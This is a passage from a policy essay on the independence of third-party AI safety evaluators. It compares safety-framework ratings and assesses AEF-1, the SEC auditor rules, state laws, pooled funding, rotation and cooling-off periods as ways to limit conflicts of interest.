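The alternative is to compare whole organisations. SaferAI is a natural choice for the tied rater because its funder has invested in Anthropic and it has an Anthropic adviser. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the written safety policies of twelve companies. The institute's experts graded the same kind of policy in one of their six domains. Five companies appear in both sets of results. The rescaled columns below set xAI to 0 and Anthropic to 100 in each set, so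 that the gaps are comparable.

| Developer | SaferAI | SaferAI, rescaled | Institute's experts | Institute's experts, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 100 | B- | 100 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 94 | C+ | 76 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22 | C | 59 |
| Meta | 21% | 28 | C- | 41 |
| xAI | 16% | 0 | D | 0 |

This calculation assumes for now that the institute and its experts have no ties to Anthropic. SaferAI puts Anthropic 6 points ahead of OpenAI, while the experts put it 24 points ahead, so the excess is −18. SaferAI puts Anthropic 78 points ahead of Google DeepMind, while the experts put it 41 points ahead, so the excess is +37. SaferAI therefore seems harsh on Anthropic in the comparison with OpenAI but seems to favour it in the comparison with Google DeepMind.

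The second result has an explanation unrelated to Anthropic. Stelling and colleagues marked Google DeepMind down for vague promises, such as a policy that "may be updated if deemed necessary". They credited Meta for clearer commitments on how it would model threats and monitor models after release.

The two ratings also cover different periods. SaferAI assessed Anthropic's policy of May 2025. Anthropic published a new version in February 2026, before the institute's experts did their grading, and the experts criticised that version for weakening a commitment to pause development.

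A more basic problem is that the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for this domain. If SaferAI's ties had led it to choose criteria that suit Anthropic, the same bias could raise Anthropic's grade in both ratings, and comparing them might not reveal it. Anthropic's first place in both therefore supports SaferAI's ranking less than it would if the two assessments were fully separate.

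SaferAI also has a closer tie to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. It helped write G42's safety policy and disclosed this in its paper. G42 came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI may have favoured work it had contributed to, or G42 may have scored well because its advisers knew what SaferAI looks for in a good policy. A rating by an organisation with no ties to G42 would help distinguish these explanations, but the institute's index does not include the company.

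The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which rates how much companies disclose, does not include it either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies out of 100, from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. Disclosure is different from safety, so a gap between this index's scores and those of the other two may reflect what each measures rather than favouritism.

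One of its lead researchers, Kevin Klyman, started a job at Google in October 2025. The team had finalised the scores by then, he took no further part, and a colleague independently reviewed his contributions. Credit analysts have inflated ratings before changing jobs, so finalising the scores before he left does not by itself remove the concern about favouritism. The independent review addresses that concern more directly. Comparing Klyman's original judgements of Google with the reviewer's would be a small test for favouritism.

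Published ratings therefore do not yet allow a sound test, though SaferAI has done much of the preparation for one. It published a score, quotations and reasons for each of its 65 criteria at each of the twelve companies, 780 judgements in all. Researchers with no ties to Anthropic or G42 could score the same documents on the same criteria without seeing SaferAI's results. This would remove the differences in dates and subject, but it would not reveal a bias in the choice of criteria.

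### Why not one overall score

Combining these figures into a single independence score can hide differences between assessors that call for different remedies. The invented assessor has a look-through exposure of 0.40, a staff share of 0.30 and a funder concentration of 0.46, which average 0.39. An assessor with no exposure, a staff share of 0.70 and the same concentration would also average 0.39. To become more independent, the invented assessor needs different funders, while the other needs to hire more widely.

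An overall score can get worse when a tie disappears. If the government replaced the fund and the employees as the assessor's only funder, exposure to the developer would fall to zero, but concentration would rise to 1, raising the average from 0.39 to 0.43. Different weights would avoid that result, but nobody has the evidence to show which weights are right. The score also omits access. An embedded evaluator with no money or staff from the developer would score as almost perfectly independent, even if the developer could remove it at any time.

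Reporting each kind of tie separately is more informative. In its reply to a Future of Life Institute survey, OpenAI listed METR and the American and British government institutes as having no financial ties to it, no governance ties and no significant commercial dependence on it. It listed Apollo Research, SecureBio and the security company Irregular only as having no governance ties. Calling all six "independent" would hide that difference. OpenAI gave no amounts, however, and it does not regard the free credits it provides to assessors as a financial incentive.

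An assessor could instead publish a short set of figures for each developer it judges. For the invented assessor, with some details added, they might be:

| What to publish | Invented assessor |
|---|---|
| Direct funding share | 10% |
| Look-through exposure, with a range if uncertain | 40% |
| Largest funder's share of revenue | 60% |
| Revenue from unknown sources | 0% |
| Staff who have worked for the developer | 3 of 10, who left one, three and six years ago |
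| Staff who took part in the assessment and have such a past job | 1 of 4 |
| Current shares, board posts and job talks | One employee owns shares |
| Who can end the assessor's access | The developer, with 30 days' notice |

The figure for people who took part in the assessment matters because "3 of 10" could mean three junior staff who never saw the report, or the director and both lead researchers. If assessors published these figures every year, researchers would also know when each tie began and ended, which they need to separate the effect of money from the effect of shared values.

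## Rules meant to protect independence

Publishing figures like these would show how strong an assessor's ties are, but someone still has to decide which ties are acceptable. A rule can forbid a tie, require the assessor to disclose it, or not address it. The rules that AI evaluators have adopted are voluntary and rely mostly on disclosure. US law forbids financial auditors from having several ties that these rules only require AI evaluators to disclose.

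### AEF-1

In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a list of minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. Evaluators apply it to themselves by filling in a checklist. AEF-1's lead author, Conrad Stosz, is head of governance at Transluce, so an evaluator that follows the standard also helped to write it.

Section 2.2 of AEF-1 forbids the "system provider" (the developer of the model under test) from exercising "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. A fee does not by itself amount to control. Transluce designed its conflict-of-interest policy to meet AEF-1's requirement that evaluators publish one, and the policy permits paid evaluations.

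Section 2.4 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest "relevant to the evaluation", including any stake the developer's competitors own in the evaluator. The checklist includes a question about whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". AEF-1 is stricter about evaluators' own shares. Kalkar and colleagues say people should take no part in evaluating a company if they or their immediate family own direct equity in it.

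The standard also covers working conditions. Adan and colleagues list open-ended access to query the model, enough computing power for exploratory tests, enough time, and freedom to choose the scope, methods and presentation. These conditions matter regardless of who pays the evaluator, because an evaluator with three days to test a model may give a reassuring verdict only because it ran out of time. But AEF-1 assumes the evaluator already has access, and does not govern which evaluators a developer gives access to.

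### Stricter rules

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter of September 2026 goes further than AEF-1 in some respects. The signatories opposed embedded evaluators having other significant business with developers or being paid according to their findings. They also wanted these evaluators not to be "owned or governed by frontier AI companies", which covers competitors as well as the company under assessment. Under their proposal, a company could redact a report only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Evaluators would have direct access to the company's board.

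The letter asks evaluators to "disclose and mitigate potential conflicts of interest", but it does not specifically mention their shares, their past jobs or their donors' investments. It is a request, and no company has to follow it.

Anthropic's criteria of October 2026 rule out equity in the company and financial or operational dependence on it. They exclude more than AEF-1 does, because an evaluator can depend on a company that does not control it. However, Anthropic itself decides whether an evaluator it has chosen meets the criteria.

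Another proposal came from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), headed by Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's policy research. AVERI's founding framework, "Frontier AI Auditing", appeared in January 2026 with 47 co-authors. According to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the framework defines four levels of assurance and argues that credible audits need deep, secure access to non-public information.

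The framework would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the developer. If the ban covers only lead auditors, their junior colleagues could still hold shares, but AEF-1's advice applies to everyone working on the evaluation. Neither the ban nor the advice would stop former employees who have sold all their shares from auditing their old colleagues.

Auditors of American public companies must follow a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, 17 CFR 210.2-01. Its general test is whether a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would think the auditor capable of objective judgement. The rule also lists ties that automatically fail this test. The audit firm, the people on the audit, and their spouses and dependants may not own the client's shares directly. Staff may not work for the client at the same time. The firm may not keep the client's books or design its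 financial systems, because it would then be auditing its own work. If an auditor is not independent, the SEC can reject the audit, and the client may have to pay for another.

The table compares the three sets of rules. A "general duty" means evaluators have to disclose the tie if they consider it a relevant potential conflict.

| Tie | AEF-1 | September 2026 letter | SEC rule |
|---|---|---|---|
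| Control by the company under assessment | Ban | Ban on ownership or governance | Ban on direct investment in the auditor |
| Control by a competitor | Disclosure of any stake | Ban on ownership or governance | No specific clause |
| Payment | Ban on financial control, but not on fees | Ban on pay that depends on findings | Ban on fees that depend on findings |
| Other services for the company | General duty | Ban if significant | Ban on a list of services |
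| Shares owned by staff or spouses | Owner should step aside | General duty | Ban on direct holdings |
| Current job at the company | Specific question | General duty | Ban |
| Recent job at the company | General duty | General duty | No influence on audits of the period worked there |
| Talks about a future job | General duty | General duty | General test |
| Donor's shares in the company | General duty | General duty | No specific clause |

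The SEC can be strict because accounting is a large profession, and a firm can usually replace an auditor who owns shares in a client. A small evaluator may have only one person who understands how a developer monitors its models. This is a good reason to permit past jobs at the developer and disclose them, but it does little to justify permitting shares, since the expert could sell them and stay on the team.

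The SEC's rule would also need additions to suit AI. It has no specific clause on competitors or donors, because a financial auditor does not rank its client against rivals and is funded by fees rather than donations. And it lets companies pay their auditors, which is the tie that most worries critics of paid evaluation.

### Bak-Coleman's objections to AEF-1

After Bak-Coleman's first post on the Forum, people involved in the project pointed him to AEF-1. He answered on December 3 with a second post about its loopholes.

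Bak-Coleman opened with a story about Andy, who founds an AI company with his sister, using their father's money. Andy gives his sister his shares and leaves to start an evaluator, which their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, with new shares to replace the old ones. Andy fears that he would lose the job and any future evaluations if his report were harsh, so he writes a favourable one. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question on AEF-1's checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

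He is right about the questions, but the general duty in section 2.4 covers everything in the story. Its weakness is that Andy decides what is relevant. Others can prove he made a false statement if he answers "no" to a precise question when the truth is "yes", but if he leaves out a conflict that nobody asked about, he can say he thought it unimportant.

The objection about jobs is the strongest. Because the checklist covers only people who "simultaneously" work for a developer, it misses people who have just left, recent consultants and anyone with a job offer. Besides the METR evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic, Bak-Coleman names Luke Hewitt, who consulted for OpenAI on AI persuasion and contributed to its published report on the model GPT-4o. Hewitt later co-wrote a Transluce study that evaluated GPT-4o's behaviour on mental health. Nothing suggests that his consulting changed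 the study, but the checklist's question about current jobs would not have revealed that he had done it.

AEF-1 could include a question about jobs, consulting and job discussions within the four-year period that the journal *PNAS* uses. This would sacrifice little expertise, because the question would not exclude anyone.

Bak-Coleman is also right that section 2.2 does not stop a developer's competitor from controlling its evaluator. OpenAI could control an organisation that assesses Anthropic without breaking that clause. The Forum could fix this by adding "or its direct competitors", a phrase the checklist already uses about staff. The change would cover control by competitors but not every investment, so Anthropic's stake in Goodfire might still require only disclosure.

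He is only partly right about relatives. AEF-1's advice on shares covers immediate family, much as the SEC's ban covers spouses and dependants. Neither would automatically exclude Andy because his sister owned a few shares. But the SEC also says an auditor does not count as independent if a parent, sibling or adult child is, for example, the client's chief executive or a director. AEF-1 could copy that clause. Friendships are harder to regulate, because no rule can define how close a friendship must be to count.

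A standard for evaluators cannot resolve the objection about future access. An evaluator can disclose that it hopes to return, but only the developer can promise to have it back. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends agreeing access rights in advance and making the developer give a specific reason whenever it refuses a request. The September letter asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, including through lawsuits. A company could still retaliate by declining to renew an agreement and giving some other reason.

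AEF-1 has no specific question about donors' shares in AI companies. Section 2.2 does not apply to a foundation that owns shares in Anthropic, because the foundation is not Anthropic itself. The general duty might apply, but an evaluator cannot disclose investments it does not know about. The evaluator could ask every donor who supplies more than, say, 5% of its revenue to declare any shares in AI companies, and publish the answers. Some donors would refuse, and the evaluator would then have to choose between their money and a complete disclosure.

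Bak-Coleman also complains that AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages, while medical journal editors' conflict-of-interest policy takes about one. The comparison is a little unfair, because AEF-1 also covers access, resources and methods. A more serious problem is that almost all of its 39 references concern AI, and about a third are to its authors' own work. Medical journals had already closed the loophole about recent jobs, and the drafters could have copied their rule.

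Supporters can reply that the standard sets minimum conditions, as its title says. The letter's signatories, some of whom work for the Forum's members, accepted that "far more work will be necessary" and wanted such conditions to be "codified, and enforced". The reply is weaker if readers don't treat AEF-1 as a minimum. When a report complies with a standard for "independent" evaluations, they may assume that someone has already ruled out the conflicts in Andy's story.

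### Illinois SB 315 and other laws

From 2028, section 10(d) of Illinois's SB 315, quoted by Charnock and colleagues, requires large developers of frontier models to hire an outside auditor each year for an "independent audit". The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with that section, which also requires it to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. An auditor could therefore find full compliance without concluding that the developer's models are safe.

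Auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of the frontier companies, according to Kalkar and colleagues. But the developer retains the auditor, which normally means choosing and paying it, so "financially independent" can hardly mean receiving no money from the developer. The requirement presumably rules out an auditor that owns shares in the developer. It is less clear whether it rules out one that gets a tenth of its revenue from the developer, or one that depends on grants from a foundation that owns the developer's shares. The law does not name a body to decide which auditors qualify.

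Under California's SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency can designate organisations that show "expertise, independence, and documented methods", but developers do not have to hire one. A developer could in principle hire a designated organisation for its Illinois audit, which would add some of the checking that the Illinois requirement lacks.

Connecticut is starting a pilot with up to five approved organisations, and companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. This gives companies more reason to look for a lenient assessor. A bill in Ohio would let the state revoke the licence of an organisation that lost its independence.

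The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill in Congress, would require the largest developers to undergo assessment every six months by organisations licensed through the Commerce Department. A separate federal discussion draft would protect licensed assessors from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This would make it harder for a developer to sue over an unflattering report, but it would also protect an assessor that carelessly cleared a dangerous model.

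### A common fund

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic would pay Accenture to embed evaluators but thought pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic for most of its income, but Faculty, the Accenture business leading the work, might come to depend on it.

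Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI. If it earned significant fees from deploying Anthropic's models, the arrangement would conflict with the September letter's condition on other commercial business. An evaluation that damaged confidence in those models could then hurt Accenture's sales.

A pooled fund would separate developers' payments from evaluators' income. Kalkar and colleagues propose one in which the law would require developers to pay fees in advance, on a sliding scale. An administrator that neither developers nor evaluators help to govern would collect the money, select the evaluators and pay them as they completed agreed stages of the work. Evaluators would receive no bonus for favourable results. They would also receive none for finding more failures, because that would reward alarmism. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests that neither the developers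 nor the original evaluator could veto.

Suppose six developers each supplied a sixth of the fund. An evaluator funded entirely by it would get about 17% of its income from each, and no company could withhold its share after a bad report. But because the industry would still supply all of the money, the fund would protect an evaluator better from one angry company than from six that all wanted lower fees or easier tests. It would also do nothing about friendships, job negotiations or access.

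Two existing oversight bodies show why compulsory funding matters. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees financial auditors in the US, collects fees under federal law and can take legal action against companies that do not pay. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, is funded by an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million for six years. Meta cannot take that money back, but the board relies on Meta for further contributions.

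Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests an AI Assessment Fund that would be quicker to set up and would not need legislation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, would convene its founding members and provide the initial funding. But when it needed more money, a voluntary fund started by the companies' own association would have the same weakness as Meta's trust.

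### Letting someone else choose the assessor

Paying evaluators from a fund does little good if each company can still choose a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that did not get the top rating for its securities from one agency could try another. The Gujarat experiment therefore changed who chose the auditors as well as who paid them.

Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, evaluators would bid for each job by submitting a written test plan. A committee with fixed terms and recusal rules would choose among the qualified bids, partly by rotation. The developer could object to an evaluator that lacked the right skills or had a documented conflict of interest, but could not pick a replacement. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) similarly proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators, because companies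 now select the vendors that carry out third-party assessments.

If a committee assigns evaluators, they no longer need to please a client to be hired again. Personal ties would remain, and evaluators could become dependent on the committee, which might come to favour those who share its members' views. The main drawback is delay. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, so a six-week bidding process would use up most of the time between releases. The committee could save time by vetting a list of evaluators in advance, but it would have few to choose from. Most of the accrediting and funding bodies that Kalkar and colleagues propose also do not exist yet.

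An assigned evaluator would still need the company's cooperation. Charnock and colleagues report that when METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The incident was also so large that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and a different funder would not have solved these problems.

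Kalkar and colleagues would let a neutral authority settle disputes over access with binding decisions. They would also let evaluators report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a company could not pass by withholding information. This could work well where the law required a pass, but a company might lose little from an inconclusive result if the assessment were voluntary.

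Technology can also protect the evaluator's secrets. MINT describes a pilot in which, according to researchers at Google DeepMind, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". A similar arrangement would have removed the advantage OpenAI had on FrontierMath from seeing most of the questions, but OpenAI would still have paid for them.

### Public money

Tax funding would free an evaluator from depending on developers or on donors who own shares in them. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, is a compromise, funded jointly by the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. Separate committees oversee its research and review the results. A similar institute for AI would need less public money than a government institute, and neither the government nor the industry would be its only source of funding.

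Public funding does not guarantee control over the work, however. Adan and colleagues examined three joint exercises by government AI institutes and found that the EU AI Office had run tests designed by others. In those exercises, it could not decide for itself what counted as a failure. Government salary caps and changing political priorities would also remain problems. Kalkar and colleagues suggest protecting the body that approves evaluators from both, perhaps by setting it up outside government.

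### Waiting periods and rotation

A cooling-off period makes people wait before moving between an evaluator and a developer. Under the SEC's rule, an audit firm can lose its independence if a client hires someone who worked on its audit into a senior financial post within about a year. Charnock and colleagues suggest contractual cooling-off periods for embedded evaluators too, but mainly to protect developers' secrets. A contract written for that purpose might stop an evaluator from joining a competitor but still let her join the company she had assessed, though that move is more likely to bias her report.

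Even a waiting period that covered the assessed company might only slightly reduce the appeal of a future job there. Suppose an evaluator earns $200,000 and a developer would pay her $800,000. Over five years, she would earn $4 million if she moved at once and $3.4 million, or 15% less, if she had to wait a year in her present job. A longer wait would be a stronger deterrent, but skilled people might then refuse evaluation jobs.

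A waiting period for people moving from developers to policy organisations would give old loyalties time to fade. It would lose more expertise than a waiting period for moves the other way, because knowledge of a company's systems goes out of date within months. Letting recruits start immediately but barring them from assessing their former employer would preserve more of that knowledge, since they could use it to assess other companies' models.

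Rotation limits how long the same people assess the same company. The SEC requires lead audit partners to leave a client after five years, but their firm can stay. METR has been a separate organisation for only three years, so a five-year limit would not yet have affected it. A shorter limit would weaken friendships between evaluators and company staff and stop evaluators from defending their own earlier decisions, but the new team would be just as dependent on the next contract. Gujarat limited audit firms to three consecutive years at each plant, and false reports were still common.

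Rotation also makes it harder for evaluators to learn how a company works, which is one purpose of embedding them. Charnock and colleagues want assessments to be continuous, partly because evaluators who know a developer's systems can respond faster to an incident. Replacing a third of the team each year would keep some of that knowledge while bringing in people with no friends at the company.

### Several assessors with different funders

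The September letter asks developers to give access to several evaluators with different viewpoints, and to let them explain where their conclusions differ. This makes a bias easier to notice and reduces the harm it can do, though it does not remove any evaluator's ties.

A second evaluator helps less the more similar it is to the first. Suppose each misses 20% of serious problems. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of those problems will get past both. But if half of each evaluator's misses come from a shared blind spot, perhaps because their staff trained in the same places, about 11% will. That is still better than the 20% that would get past one evaluator alone.

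Anthropic's evaluators already have different sources of money, since METR relies mainly on donations and Accenture charges fees. They will be a check on each other only if they examine some of the same questions. If METR studies the pace of research while Accenture tests safeguards, Anthropic will have only one opinion on each subject.

Having two evaluators answer every question would take more of the company's time, expose its secrets to more people and occupy more of the few available experts. To reduce this burden, a second evaluator could answer only the questions that matter most and leave the most room for bias, such as whether the overall risk is low. It could write down its answers before seeing the first evaluator's, so that neither felt pressure to agree.
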